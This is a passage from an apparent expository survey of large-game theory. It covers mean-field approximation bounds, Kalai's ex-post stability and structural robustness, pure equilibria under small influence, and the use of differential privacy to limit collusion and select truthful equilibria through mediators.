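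Players also have to find the equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues analyse a learning procedure for games in which an action's payoff falls as more players choose it, and each player sees only her own noisy payoff after each round. After T rounds, their bound on the expected gap is n^(3/4)/√T + n^(−1/4), up to constants and logarithmic factors. More rounds do not reduce the second term, which shrinks much more slowly than 1/√n as n grows.

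### Mean-field games

In a *mean-field game*, each player controls her own state over time, such as her wealth or her position on a road, and her payoff depends on that state and on the distribution of everybody's states. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) independently proposed solving such games by assuming a continuum of players. One solves a single player's problem for a given path of the distribution, then looks for a path that results when everybody follows that solution. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026), Huang and colleagues were the first to show, for a general class of such games, that the gap is of order 1/√n when n players use these strategies.

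Most bounds of this kind average over the players' starting states, so a player who starts with extreme wealth might still gain a lot by deviating. Djete and Touzi proved that, under a strong continuity condition, the largest gain over all players and starting states also goes to zero. Under the more usual condition, their result covers every player whose starting state lies within a range that grows as a power of n.

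The constants in front of 1/√n can be large. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) treats players who plan for the worst of several possible models of how states evolve. With payoffs measured as discounted sums, its bound contains the factor 1/(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor. This is 100 at δ = 0.9 and 10,000 at δ = 0.99. If payoffs are rescaled so that a constant payoff of 1 per round is worth 1 in total, the factors fall to 10 and 100.

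The gap can shrink more slowly than 1/√n if small errors in the distribution grow over time. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, constructed a game in which players move between a left and a right state, and the side with more players attracts still more. In the mean-field solution, players split evenly at every even-numbered step. In a finite population, the first random imbalance is of order 1/√n and grows about fivefold every two steps, so all players are on the same side after a number of steps proportional to log n. With H steps, the gap is proportional to H unless n is at least of order 2ᴴ, which is about a billion for 30 steps. In an infinite-horizon version with discount factor δ = 0.9, the gap can be as large as order n^(−0.15), so halving it can take nearly a hundred times as many players.

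In some dynamic games, the gap closes faster than 1/√n. In the trading game of *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), the mean-field strategies leave a gap of order 1/n, although the paths of play approach the limit only at the rate 1/√n. This bound holds from the start of the game, when nobody has a position yet, and does not extend to play after arbitrary deviations.

All of these results show that an equilibrium of the limit game is nearly an equilibrium of the finite one. The converse, that every equilibrium of the finite game is near one of the limit game, can fail in dynamic games, as it does when neighbours see the exact count of contributions.

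### Regret after a one-shot game

Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, studied exact equilibria of one-shot games and asked whether they survive changes in the rules, such as letting players revise their choices after seeing what the others did. In a mixed equilibrium, nobody can gain on average by changing her strategy, but once the actions are drawn, a player may wish she had chosen differently. Suppose only two people play the stay-home-or-go-out game with h = 0.7. With probability 0.09 both go out and get 0, and each would have gained 0.7 by staying at home. With probability 0.49 both stay at home, and each would have gained 0.3 by going out.

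A strategy profile is *(η, ρ)-stable* if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no player can gain more than η by changing only her own action once all the actions are realised.

Hoeffding's inequality gives both numbers for the go-out game. If m people each go out independently with probability c, the share x who do so satisfies

Pr(|x − c| > d) ≤ 2e^(−2d²m).

Take a player with 1,000 opponents and let d = 0.05. The exponent is −2 · 0.0025 · 1,000 = −5, so the share strays from c by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2e^(−5), or about 0.013. Otherwise going out pays within 0.05 of h, and she can gain no more than 0.05 by revising. (If c = ½, the true probability is only about 0.0014.)

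This covers one player, but every player's regret depends on the same total. If K people go out, each player at home has K opponents who are out, and each player who is out has K − 1. Applying the inequality to K shows that the probability that at least one of the 1,001 players can gain more than 0.05 is at most 0.014.

| Opponents | Probability of a gain above 0.05 from revising, at most | Gain that revising exceeds with probability at most 1% |
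|---|---|---|
| 100 | no useful bound | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 0.009% | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.016 |

As the population n grows, the probability of failure falls exponentially for a fixed gap, but the gap falls only like 1/√n for a fixed probability of failure. A statement that large games become stable "at an exponential rate" is about the probability of failure.

Kalai's theorem applies to games in which players may have private *types*, such as a taste or a piece of information, which they learn before they act. The sets of types and actions are finite, and payoffs depend on the others only through the share of players with each combination of type and action. Payoffs also vary continuously with these shares, to a degree that does not depend on n. For each η there are constants A and B, with B below 1, such that every equilibrium of every such game with n players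 is (η, ABⁿ)-stable. An earlier draft, *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai 2001), contains the full proof.

Anonymity restricts these games less than it may seem, because a type can also describe a player's role. For example, a seller may care only about what buyers do. The game still meets the anonymity condition if some players are certain to have the type "buyer" and others the type "seller".

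Kalai calls this *self-purification*. Schmeidler had shown that a game with a continuum of players has a pure equilibrium. In a large finite game, if the players follow any mixed equilibrium, the resulting actions are almost certainly an approximate pure equilibrium.

The equilibria of large games also hold approximately when some players do not follow them. If 50 of a player's 1,000 opponents go out or stay at home for reasons of their own, the expected share of people outside changes by at most 0.05, and so does what she can gain by deviating. Gradwohl and Kalai report a general result by Gradwohl and Reingold that, if influence is low, every equilibrium stays approximately optimal for the remaining players when a fixed fraction of the population acts arbitrarily. Anonymous games whose payoffs jump have at least one equilibrium that stays approximately optimal when a number of players proportional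 to √n act arbitrarily.

### Changing the rules of the game

Game theorists often do not know who moves first in practice, who can see whom, or whether people can change their minds. Suppose that each player independently prefers one of two computers, each with probability ½. She gets 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others whose choice she matches. If everyone chooses simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for all players to choose their favourites. With two players, if the second sees what the first has bought, she does better to copy the first. With many players, someone who sees the others' choices does better to abandon her favourite only if more than five ninths of them (about 55.6%) have the other computer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a split this uneven among 1,000 opponents has probability at most 0.4%.

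Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, a short survey, defines an *alteration* of a game. It is any finite game, with any order of moves and possibly with additional players, that meets these conditions:

- the original players take part, and their types have the same probabilities as before;
- every way in which play can end assigns each original player one of her original actions, and pays her what the original game would have paid for those actions;
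- whatever the others do, each player can still make sure that she ends up with any given one of her original actions.

Alterations of the game can let players move in sequence, talk beforehand, make binding commitments, revise their choices several times or delegate the decision to an outsider. An equilibrium is *structurally robust* if it remains an equilibrium in every alteration when players keep their original actions and probabilities. In the approximate version, the probability that play reaches a point where some player can gain more than η must be at most ρ. Under the conditions of Kalai's theorem, ρ again falls exponentially with n.

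*Large Robust Games* (Kalai 2002), a draft of the 2004 paper, includes a lemma that derives robustness from stability. If an equilibrium is (η, ρ)-stable, then for every ζ > 0 it is robust with gap η + ζ and failure probability nρ/ζ. Suppose that at some point in the altered game a player expects to gain more than η + ζ by changing her plan. No gain can exceed 1, so she must assign probability greater than ζ to situations where her hindsight gain is above η. Such situations have total probability at most ρ, so the points at which she expects to gain this much have total probability at most ρ/ζ. Summing over the n players gives nρ/ζ.

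The factor n/ζ has little effect when ρ is exponentially small, but a large one in smaller populations. In the go-out game with 10,000 opponents, η = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01, the failure probability is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 2,000 opponents, the lemma gives a number above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

Two limits of this theorem matter for repeated play. First, the original strategies remain a Nash equilibrium of the altered game, but they are not necessarily optimal after every history. In Kalai's example, equal numbers of women and men choose between computers M and I. Everyone wants to match as many people as possible, but the women prefer to match on M and the men on I. The women choose first. It is a Nash equilibrium for everybody to plan to choose I, but with one woman and one man it rests on an empty threat, because the man would follow the woman if she chose M. With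 a million of each, at least a million people must deviate before anyone's planned choice of I becomes a mistake. Second, playing the game again tomorrow does not count as an alteration, because today's actions then also affect tomorrow's payoffs. Gradwohl and Kalai list this case among the open problems. The robustness of the one-shot equilibrium therefore does not rule out that neighbours who meet every year sustain contributions by threats.

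### When types depend on each other

Hoeffding's inequality requires the players' choices to be independent, so Kalai's theorem requires independent types. Gradwohl and Kalai use the example of a television programme to show what can go wrong without independence. The programme's quality is high or low with equal probability. Each player is a discriminating viewer with probability 2/3. Discriminating viewers learn the quality in advance and stay at home if and only if it is high. The other players do not care about the programme and get 0.5 at home and 1 − x outside.

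In a large population, at least about two thirds of the people go out if the programme is bad, and at most about one third if it is good. A player who does not care about the programme therefore gets at most about 1/3 from going out if it is bad, and at least about 2/3 if it is good. Whatever these players do, some of them would gain at least about 1/6 by revising their choice in at least one of the two cases. The probability of this is at least about one half, however many people play, because the viewers' choices all depend on the same programme, so the variation in those choices does not average out.

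Later work weakened the requirement that types be independent. Gradwohl and Reingold showed that robustness still holds if types are only pairwise independent. Kalai and Shmaya studied repeated play with fixed, interdependent types and found that players learn to predict the crowd, so regret disappears over time. For example, if the programme is a series whose quality hardly changes, people will know after many episodes how many others to expect outside.

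Smoothness is also necessary. Suppose everybody wants to buy the same computer as a single expert, but they choose at random because they don't yet know the expert's choice. About half of the buyers will then regret their choice, however large the population is.

### Pure equilibria

So far the players have randomised, and the resulting chance variation loses them an amount of order 1/√n. They can do better if each plays the right fixed action. In the go-out game with 1,001 players and h = 0.7, it is an exact equilibrium for 301 particular players to go out and the other 700 to stay home. Each of the 301 meets 300 of her 1,000 opponents outside and gets 0.7, the same as at home. Any of the 700 who went out instead would meet 301 and get 0.699.

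Azrieli and Shmaya (2013) proved that every anonymous game with influence λ has a pure equilibrium with a gap of at most 2kλ.

1. Replace the game by one in which a player who chooses an action with probability 0.37 adds exactly 0.37 to the count for that action. This requires payoffs for fractional counts, which Azrieli and Shmaya define without making the payoffs any steeper. The new game has an equilibrium, in which every action that a player uses is a best reply to the expected counts.
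2. Round the mixtures as for Rashid's theorem, so that each player has one fixed action that she was already using. Only the rounding of k − 1 players changes the total counts, so the counts that any player faces, summed over all actions, change by at most 2k.
3. An opponent who switches changes the counts by 2 in total and a payoff by at most λ. The change in step 2 therefore moves each payoff by at most kλ. A player's own action may have become worse by kλ and an alternative better by kλ, which adds up to 2kλ.

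Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had proved a bound of order k²λ and conjectured that k² could be replaced by k.

With smooth payoffs, λ is at most 2L/(n − 1), so the gap is at most 4kL/(n − 1). In the go-out game with 1,001 players, this bound is 0.004. The rate 1/n is the best possible in general, as the game of conformists and contrarians shows. There λ is 1/(n − 1), so for a hundred players the theorem gives a gap of at most about 0.04. The game has no exact pure equilibrium when n is even, and every payoff is a multiple of 1/(n − 1), so in any pure profile somebody can gain at least 1/(n − 1).

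The theorem does not require λ to shrink like 1/n, and a pure equilibrium can exist even where randomising players almost never reach one. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a town whose people want the restaurant to be busy but not crowded. If the town has 2,000,001 people, going out can have a payoff of 1 when the number of others at the restaurant is within 477 of a million. Outside that range, the payoff falls by 0.05 per person until it reaches zero. Staying at home has a payoff of about ½, which is the average payoff from going out if everybody tosses a coin, so tossing a coin is an equilibrium. But attendance typically misses a million by several hundred people. Going out then has a payoff of 1 about half of the time and 0 about half of the time, and in nearly every case many people would gain ½ by changing their choice afterwards. The theorem still guarantees a pure equilibrium with a gap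 of at most 2 · 2 · 0.05 = 0.2, and everybody staying at home is one.

### Without anonymity

If it matters who does what, influence must be much smaller to guarantee a pure equilibrium. Azrieli and Shmaya proved that any game with

λ ≤ η / √(8n ln(2kn))

has a pure equilibrium with gap η. The proof is a form of self-purification. Take a mixed equilibrium and let the players carry it out. Given her opponents' random actions, the payoff from any one of a player's actions strays from its mean by more than η/2 with probability below 1/(kn). There are kn combinations of a player and an action, so with positive probability none of these payoffs strays that far, and then nobody can gain more than η by revising.

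The logarithm comes from having to control kn separate events. In an anonymous game, one histogram is enough for all players, but if identities matter, each player's payoff may depend on a different set of people. With λ = 1/n and two actions, the theorem gives a gap of 0.26 for a thousand players and 0.011 for a million. For anonymous games with the same influence, the bound 2kλ is 0.004 for a thousand players and 0.000004 for a million.

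The condition is hard to meet in social networks. Suppose each of a million people chooses between two actions and cares about the share of her friends who choose each one. Her influence on a friend is then one divided by the friend's number of friends. For a gap of 0.1, the theorem requires everybody to have about 110,000 friends.

The condition depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, but a very large number of actions can still make it much stricter. If each player has 2^(n/2) actions, it becomes roughly λ ≤ 0.6η/n. Azrieli and Shmaya showed that this cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In their example, half of the players each hold a separate coin for every player in the other half, and an action sets each of these coins to heads or tails. The influence is 1/n, but in every pure profile some player can gain more than ⅛ by deviating.

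With two actions, the threshold near 1/√n is also almost the best possible. In one example, n/2 women and n/2 men control a square array of lights with n/2 rows and n/2 columns. Each woman has a switch that flips all the lights in her row, and each man has one that flips all the lights in his column. A woman's payoff is the number of lights on in her row minus the number off, and a man's is the number off in his column minus the number on. Both payoffs are multiplied by a factor of order 1/√n and cut off at −1 and 1.

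Azrieli and Shmaya used a counting argument to show that for large n there is an initial arrangement of the lights such that, whatever the women do, more than a third of the columns are far out of balance. Suppose that no man can gain more than ⅓ by using his switch. Then the men with unbalanced columns must get the full payoff of 1, and the others must get at least −1/6, because flipping the switch reverses the sign of a man's payoff. The men's total payoff is therefore well above zero. Apart from the effect of the cut-off, the game is zero-sum between the men and the women, so some woman gets less than −1/6 and would gain more than ⅓ by flipping her switch. Every pure profile therefore has a gap of more than ⅓.

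On the scale from 0 to 1, the influence in this game is at most 30/√n, and every pure profile has a gap above 1/6. With a million players, the influence is at most 0.03, and every two-action anonymous game with the same influence has a pure equilibrium with a gap of at most 0.12.

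## 2014 to 2017: Why a noisy public histogram forces near-equilibrium play

In 2014, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman circulated an explicit bound on the gap for repeated games, which they published as *An Antifolk Theorem for Large Repeated Games* (2017). Their bound applies to a population of any size, unlike the limit theorems of Green, Sabourian, and Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky. If the public signal satisfies differential privacy, play in every round is an approximate equilibrium of the stage game, with a gap that depends only on the noise and the discount factor.

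### Differential privacy as a property of signals

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records go into a published statistic. It requires that changing one person's record hardly change the probability of any published result. In a repeated game, the players' actions correspond to the records and the public signal to the statistic.

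Let a and a′ be two action profiles that differ in the action of a single player. A public signal satisfies *(ε, γ)-differential privacy* if, for all such pairs and every set E of possible signals,

Pr(E | a) ≤ e^ε · Pr(E | a′) + γ.

Since a and a′ can trade places, this bound limits both increases and decreases in the probability of E when one player switches. ε limits the proportional change in the probability. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, an alarm that goes off with probability 10% when everybody contributes must go off with probability between 9.9% and 10.1% when one neighbour refuses. γ allows for rare events that reveal a player's action. For example, if a clerk picks one of the n neighbours at random each year and publishes only what that neighbour did, a refusal is revealed with probability 1/n, and the signal satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and γ = 1/n. With an exact count, γ must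 be 1 whatever ε is, because a refusal is certain to change the announcement.

When both parameters are small, the total variation distance that one player can cause in the signal is small too. Rearranging the definition gives

Pr(E | a) − Pr(E | a′) ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · Pr(E | a) + γ ≤ ε + γ,

because 1 − e^(−ε) is never more than ε. With ε = 0, the definition is simply a bound of γ on the total variation distance.

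Pai and colleagues prefer two parameters to one because two give a tighter bound when players see several signals at once. If a round produces a hundred signals, each with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0, adding up the parameters gives a total ε of 0.1, and a bound on the total variation distance would grow in the same way. A theorem by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan shows that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of signals if a small γ is allowed, so the hundred signals together satisfy the definition with ε = 0.037 and γ = 0.001. The players can therefore see a noisy price, a noisy histogram and many other signals, and the equilibrium theorem still applies with somewhat larger parameters.

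Any further processing of the signal also preserves privacy. If the neighbours round the noisy share, cut it off at 0 and 1 or use it to trigger an alarm, the result is at least as private as the noisy share itself. No rule for deciding when to punish can therefore recover information about one neighbour that the noise has hidden.

### The theorem and its proof

Take any repeated game with payoffs between 0 and 1, discount factor δ and a public signal that satisfies (ε, γ)-differential privacy. After every public history of every perfect public equilibrium, the players' actions form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game with gap

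η = (δ / (1 − δ)) · (ε + γ).

To prove this, pick a player and a public history. Let α be the mixed strategy profile that the equilibrium prescribes for the coming round, b the player's best reply to the others in that round, and g what she would gain in that round by playing b. Let V(s) be her expected payoff from the next round on if the signal is s and everybody follows the equilibrium.

1. Suppose that she plays b once and then returns to her equilibrium strategy. All strategies depend only on public signals, so her choice of b affects later play only by changing the probabilities of the signals. After any given signal s she expects V(s), whether or not she has deviated.
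2. In equilibrium this deviation cannot pay. The present round has weight 1 − δ and the future has weight δ, so (1 − δ)·g is at most δ times the difference between her expected V(s) under α and her expected V(s) when she plays b.
3. V(s) is a discounted average of payoffs between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The difference in step 2 is therefore largest when V(s) is 1 for each signal that becomes less likely if she deviates, and 0 for all other signals. Let E be the set of signals that become less likely. The difference is then at most Pr(E | α) minus the probability of E when she plays b.
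4. By differential privacy, this is at most ε + γ. (The definition concerns fixed actions. If players randomise, both sides of the inequality are averages over fixed actions, so it still holds.)
5. Hence (1 − δ)·g ≤ δ(ε + γ). Dividing by 1 − δ gives the bound.

Step 3 assumes the harshest possible punishment, a permanent drop in payoff from 1 to 0, applied to exactly the signals that point to a deviation. Even then, the threat of punishment reduces a player's gain from deviating by at most δ(ε + γ).

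The clerk who miscounts contributions by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability shows how loose the theorem's bound can be. One refusal shifts the distribution of the announced count by a total variation distance of ⅓, so ε = 0 and γ = ⅓. The theorem therefore rules out full contribution when (δ / (1 − δ)) / 3 is below 0.2, which means δ below 0.375. The neighbours' rule of stopping for good after an announcement of n − 2 or less sustains full contribution only if δ is at least 0.5. The thresholds differ because step 3 of the proof uses a loss of 1 when all contributions end, while a neighbour's payoff falls only from 0.8 to 0.2. Using the actual loss of 0.6 in step 3 raises the theorem's threshold to 0.5.

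The factor δ / (1 − δ) is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99, so the theorem constrains patient players only when the population is far larger or the noise much greater. Sugaya and Wolitzky later reduced this factor to roughly its square root for play averaged over all rounds. In his lecture notes *Using Differential Privacy to Analyze the Equilibria of Repeated Games*, Roth (2014) likewise holds δ fixed as n grows, since a player's patience does not depend on the size of the population.

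### Payoffs that jump

The proof uses nothing about the payoffs except their range, so they may be discontinuous and may depend on which players take which actions. The distribution of the signals, however, must change smoothly when one player switches actions.

But payoffs sometimes carry information too. In the party example, guests care whether their number is odd or even. If the host publishes only a noisy attendance figure, the theorem applies to guests who base their later behaviour on that figure alone. However, each guest can also tell from her own enjoyment whether the number was even, and one more or one fewer guest always changes the answer. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which guests respond to their own enjoyment.

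Pai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each player's realised payoff depends only on her own action and the public signal, and equals her stage-game payoff on average. If realised payoffs also lie between 0 and 1, as Roth requires, the reasoning in steps 3 and 4 shows that one player's switch changes another's expected payoff by at most ε + γ. The assumption therefore implies small influence, and no signal with small ε and γ can fit the party. A noisy histogram does fit payoffs that are linear in the shares, as in the contribution game. As Roth observes, the errors have mean zero, so players who calculate their payoffs from the announced shares are right on average.

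### A histogram with normal noise

Suppose that after each round everybody sees the histogram with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ added to each share. When one player switches, one share falls by 1/n and another rises by 1/n, so the histogram moves by a Euclidean distance of √2/n. By a standard theorem on normal noise, the announcement then satisfies (ε, γ)-differential privacy with

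ε = (√2 / (σn)) · √(2 ln(1.25/γ)),

as long as this is at most 1. The same noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and γ, since a smaller γ only requires a larger ε. The theorem adds the two, so neither should be much larger than the other. With γ = 1/n,

ε + γ = (2 / (σn)) · √(ln(1.25n)) + 1/n.

For a fixed σ, the gap is therefore of order

(δ / (1 − δ)) · √(log n) / n.

For example, with σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.9 the bound falls below 0.2, and so excludes full contribution, at about 5,400 neighbours.

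In Kalai's one-shot games, where everybody sees the histogram exactly, independent randomisation leaves regret of order 1/√n. The gap shrinks faster here because one player's effect on the histogram falls like 1/n, while the error in the announcement does not shrink as n grows. That error is enough to hide each player's effect, so the theorem does not require players to randomise or tremble.

### Empty threats and private memories

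In a perfect public equilibrium, neighbours cannot make threats they would not want to carry out or base their play on anything but public signals. Pai and colleagues show that allowing either would not help the neighbours cooperate beyond the bound.

Suppose first that the strategies are public but form only a Nash equilibrium, so some threats may be empty. The same gap then holds after every public history that occurs with positive probability. Let such a history have probability q and length t. If a player deviates only after this history, her payoff from the whole game changes by q·δᵗ times the amount in the earlier proof. Since q is positive, we can divide by q·δᵗ to get the same inequality. The argument gives no bound after a history that never occurs, because a bad plan there does not lower the player's payoff. If the noise gives every signal a positive probability whatever the players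 do, every finite history can occur, so the bound holds after all of them. Empty threats do not widen the gap, because step 3 already allows for the worst punishment possible with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Players may also base later choices on their own past actions. A neighbour who tosses a coin in spring to decide whether to contribute can make her autumn contribution depend on the result, which nobody else saw. For such strategies, Pai and colleagues use *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's plan must be optimal after anything she may have seen and done, given what she should then believe about the others. They assume that every signal is possible after any combination of actions, so these beliefs are always well defined.

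If the neighbour remembers her deviation, her own later play may change, and the future after signal s is no longer the same. The proof therefore has her deviate once and afterwards behave as if she had taken the action that her equilibrium strategy drew for that round. Her deviation again changes the future only through the public signal, and the rest of the proof still holds.

An outsider who has seen all the public signals, but none of the private coin flips, would expect a certain mixture of actions from each player. These mixtures form an approximate Nash equilibrium with the same gap. Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, and they do so here because, once the public signals are known, one player's past actions reveal nothing about another's.

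### Private signals

If each player receives her own signal, this independence can fail. When two drivers meet at a crossing, a traffic light that shows green to one and red to the other lets them avoid both collisions and needless waiting, and each driver does best to obey it if the other does. The drivers could not reproduce this pattern by tossing independent coins. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player receives a private recommendation and does best to follow it, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations.

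In a repeated game, earlier private observations can coordinate play as the traffic light does. If two players each received a noisy report of the same event last week, their information is correlated but not shared. Pai and colleagues prove that if the private signals of all players, taken together, satisfy (ε, γ)-differential privacy, then play in each round of a sequential equilibrium is an approximate *correlated* equilibrium of the stage game. The gap is again (δ / (1 − δ))·(ε + γ). They leave open the converse, whether suitable private signals can support every sequence of correlated equilibria.

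The weaker conclusion loses nothing in the contribution game. Refusing to contribute gives a player a payoff 0.2 higher than contributing, whatever the others do, so no recommendation can make contributing optimal. After any private observations, a neighbour still contributes with probability at most 5η.

Privacy is harder to achieve when it has to cover the signals of all players together. Suppose that after each round everyone privately learns, with normal noise of fixed size, what each of her k actions would have paid. Researchers on learning in games often use signals of this kind. One player's switch changes each of these kn numbers by at most the influence λ, which moves the whole list by a Euclidean distance of order λ√(kn). The gap is then of order

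(δ / (1 − δ)) · λ · √(kn · log(1/λ)).

If λ falls like 1/n, this bound falls only like √(k log n / n), much more slowly than for a public histogram. The errors in the players' reports are independent, so anyone who could read all the reports could average out much of the noise and detect a deviation that no single player would notice. The definition guards against this even if the players never share their reports.

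### Cartels that see only the price

Pai and colleagues also apply their theorem to collusion among firms, using the model in which Edward Green and Robert Porter studied price wars in 1984. Each of n firms chooses a quantity qᵢ between 0 and 1 and pays a cost of qᵢ to produce it. The market price is

p = θ · P(average quantity),

where P is a decreasing demand function and θ is a random demand shock with mean 1 whose logarithm is normally distributed. The firms see the price and nothing else.

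Taking logarithms turns the shock into an additive error: log p = log θ + log P(average quantity). One firm can change the average by at most 1/n, so it can change log P by at most a constant times 1/n if P′/P is bounded. The log price is a single number with normal noise of fixed size. The price is a function of its logarithm, so it is just as private.

The histogram calculation gives a gap of order (δ / (1 − δ))·√(log n)/n. In the 2014 text, Pai and colleagues print √(log n / n) for this example, with n under the root. This is a valid upper bound, but it is too large by a factor of √n. Their own corollary gives √(log n)/n whenever one player can change the signal by at most order 1/n, and Roth's notes give the same rate for the market as for the histogram. For 10,000 firms, √(log n)/n is about 0.0003 and √(log n / n) is about 0.03.

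Suppose a cartel faces the price P(x) = 2 − x, where x is the average quantity. A firm that produces q earns q(1 − x) on average. The firms do best together when each produces ½ and earns ¼. If one of 60 firms doubles its output, it earns nearly ½ and lowers the price by only about half a percent. If demand shocks typically move the price by 10% and δ is 0.9, steps 1 to 5 limit the deterrent to 0.20 per round, even if the firm could lose everything in a price war. The firm gains 0.24 by doubling its output, so no perfect public equilibrium can hold the 60 firms to the cartel's output.

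The theorem is less effective against mild collusion. When every firm in a large market produces 0.9, each earns 0.09, and switching to full output raises this only to about 0.1. The gap is therefore 0.01, even though each firm would earn just 0.001 in the one-shot equilibrium with a thousand firms. The proof gives a stronger result here than the theorem, because a small increase in output is also harder to detect than a large one. Applied to this deviation, the proof limits the margin between price and cost to order 1/n, while a general bound of η on the gap would allow a margin of √η.

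### When the stakes shrink too

A bound on the gap rules out less when the stakes are lower. In the contribution game, the stake stays at 0.2 no matter how long the street is. In Hume's meadow example, the stake may shrink as the group grows, because the cost of draining one meadow does not increase with the number of people who share it. If a thousand neighbours share the meadow, each need pay only a thousandth of the bill.

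If each neighbour's benefit is x, the share of the others who pay, and her own payment is 0.25/n, the only exact equilibrium of the stage game is still the one in which nobody pays. But no neighbour can gain more than 0.25/n by changing her action, so every profile, including the one in which everyone pays, is an approximate equilibrium with that gap. The bound for a noisy histogram is of order √(log n)/n, which shrinks more slowly than 0.25/n, so it never rules out any profile on this street.

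A better theorem would not exclude cooperation either, because the neighbours can sustain it. Suppose that the published share has a normal error with standard deviation 0.05, that δ is 0.9, and that everyone stops paying for good once the published share falls below 0.85. If all of them pay, a false alarm occurs with probability 0.13% per round. A refusal raises this probability by at least 0.089/n. The refuser saves 0.25/n in one round, which is worth 0.025/n after multiplying by 1 − δ, but the higher risk of an alarm lowers her payoff by about 0.079/n, roughly three times as much. Full payment is therefore an equilibrium on a street of any length. It gives each neighbour 0.99, about 1% less than without false alarms, while the exact equilibrium of the stage game gives them nothing.

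One player's visibility in the histogram and her private stake both shrink in proportion to 1/n here, so a threat that deters her from refusing to pay on a short street also deters her on a long one. If her stake shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, the theorem would rule out full payment on every sufficiently long street.

### The bad equilibria go too

The theorem also rules out repeated-game equilibria that are worse than any equilibrium of the stage game. The contribution game has none, but suppose that each neighbour can dump rubbish in the street, which takes effort worth 0.2 and makes the street worse for the others. A neighbour gets 1 − 0.8y when a share y of the others dump, minus 0.2 if she dumps too. Nobody has a reason to dump in a single round, so in the only equilibrium everyone gets 1. However, the others can hold a neighbour down to 0.2 if they all dump. If the neighbours are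 patient and see exactly what each of them does, the folk theorem allows equilibria in which everyone gets little more than 0.2. For example, they could all dump on most days, and each would comply because abstaining would lead the others to dump even more.

With a noisy histogram and enough neighbours, such a custom cannot last. A neighbour gains 0.2 by not dumping, so with a gap of η she dumps with probability at most 5η. Everyone's expected payoff in each round is then at least 1 − 5η. Computer scientists measure the harm from bad equilibria by the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. In this game, noise reduces it from nearly 5 to nearly 1. Pai and colleagues note that ruling out so many equilibria also makes predictions more precise.

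If the stage game has several equilibria, predictions may remain loose. For example, if everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, motorists can switch sides every year or choose a side based on last year's noisy count. Any sequence of one-shot equilibria is an equilibrium of the repeated game, and Pai and colleagues regard their theorem as tight for public signals in this sense.

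### Advice that depends little on any one player

The argument that explains why threats lose their force can also explain why people would be willing to tell the truth. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies a *mediator*, which collects private information from players and then suggests an action to each. For example, drivers tell a navigation app where they are and where they want to go, and it proposes routes. The mediator cannot make payments or force anyone to follow its advice, and players can ignore the mediator altogether. The game is played only once.

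A mediator that calculates an equilibrium for the reported information and tells everyone their part in it can give players a reason to lie. A game can have several equilibria, and a small change in one driver's report may lead the app to pick a different one. She could then lie about her destination to send other cars off her road, even if each driver has very little effect on the others' travel times.

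Kearns and colleagues prevent this by requiring *joint differential privacy*. When a player changes her report, the probability of any combination of suggestions to the other players may change by at most a factor of e^ε plus an additive γ. Her own suggestion may depend on her report in any way, because she needs a route to her own destination.

Suppose that the mediator satisfies this condition and finds, with probability at least 1 − β, a pure-strategy equilibrium with gap η for the true information. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player can then gain more than

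η + ε + γ + β

by lying, disobeying or staying away, provided that the others report truthfully and follow the advice. The first term is what she could gain by disobeying when everybody has told the truth. A lie also changes the distribution of the others' actions, but by steps 3 and 4 of the earlier proof this is worth at most ε + γ to her. The last term allows for the cases in which the mediator fails. The factor δ / (1 − δ) is missing because there is no future. This holds whatever the others' private information is, so nobody needs to have beliefs about it.

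Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, constructed such a mediator for *congestion games*, in which players choose sets of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and the payoff from using each facility depends on how many players use it. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues for these games simulates drivers who take turns switching to better routes, and it counts the drivers on each road with a noisy counter. Each driver's suggested route depends only on her own destination and the history of the counters, so only the counters have to be private. The noise can be small because each simulated driver switches only a few times. Once she has found a good route, a single switch by someone else changes her payoff very little, so many others must move before she has a reason to move again.

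For general games with small influence, Kearns and colleagues can compute only correlated equilibria privately. This is enough if the mediator can check the players' reports, as it may in organ matching by testing blood types. It may not be enough if players can lie. For example, a mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to send one holidaymaker to the beach or the mountain. A second holidaymaker gets ½ for going to the beach, plus 1 for being with the first if social, or for being elsewhere if antisocial. The mediator sends the second to the beach if they report being social, and to wherever the first is not if they report being antisocial. A social person who tells the truth gets 1 on average. One who pretends to be antisocial and then does the opposite of what the mediator suggests always meets the first, and gets 1.25 on average. The mediator is still perfectly private, because the first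 player's suggestion does not depend on the second's report.

This loophole closes if the mediator computes a Nash equilibrium, because a player's suggestion then tells her nothing useful about the others' random choices. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) extended these stronger mediators, which need not check reports, to games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and a few numbers that summarize everyone's actions, such as a histogram over a few actions. In 2015 it was still open whether such mediators exist for every game with small influence.

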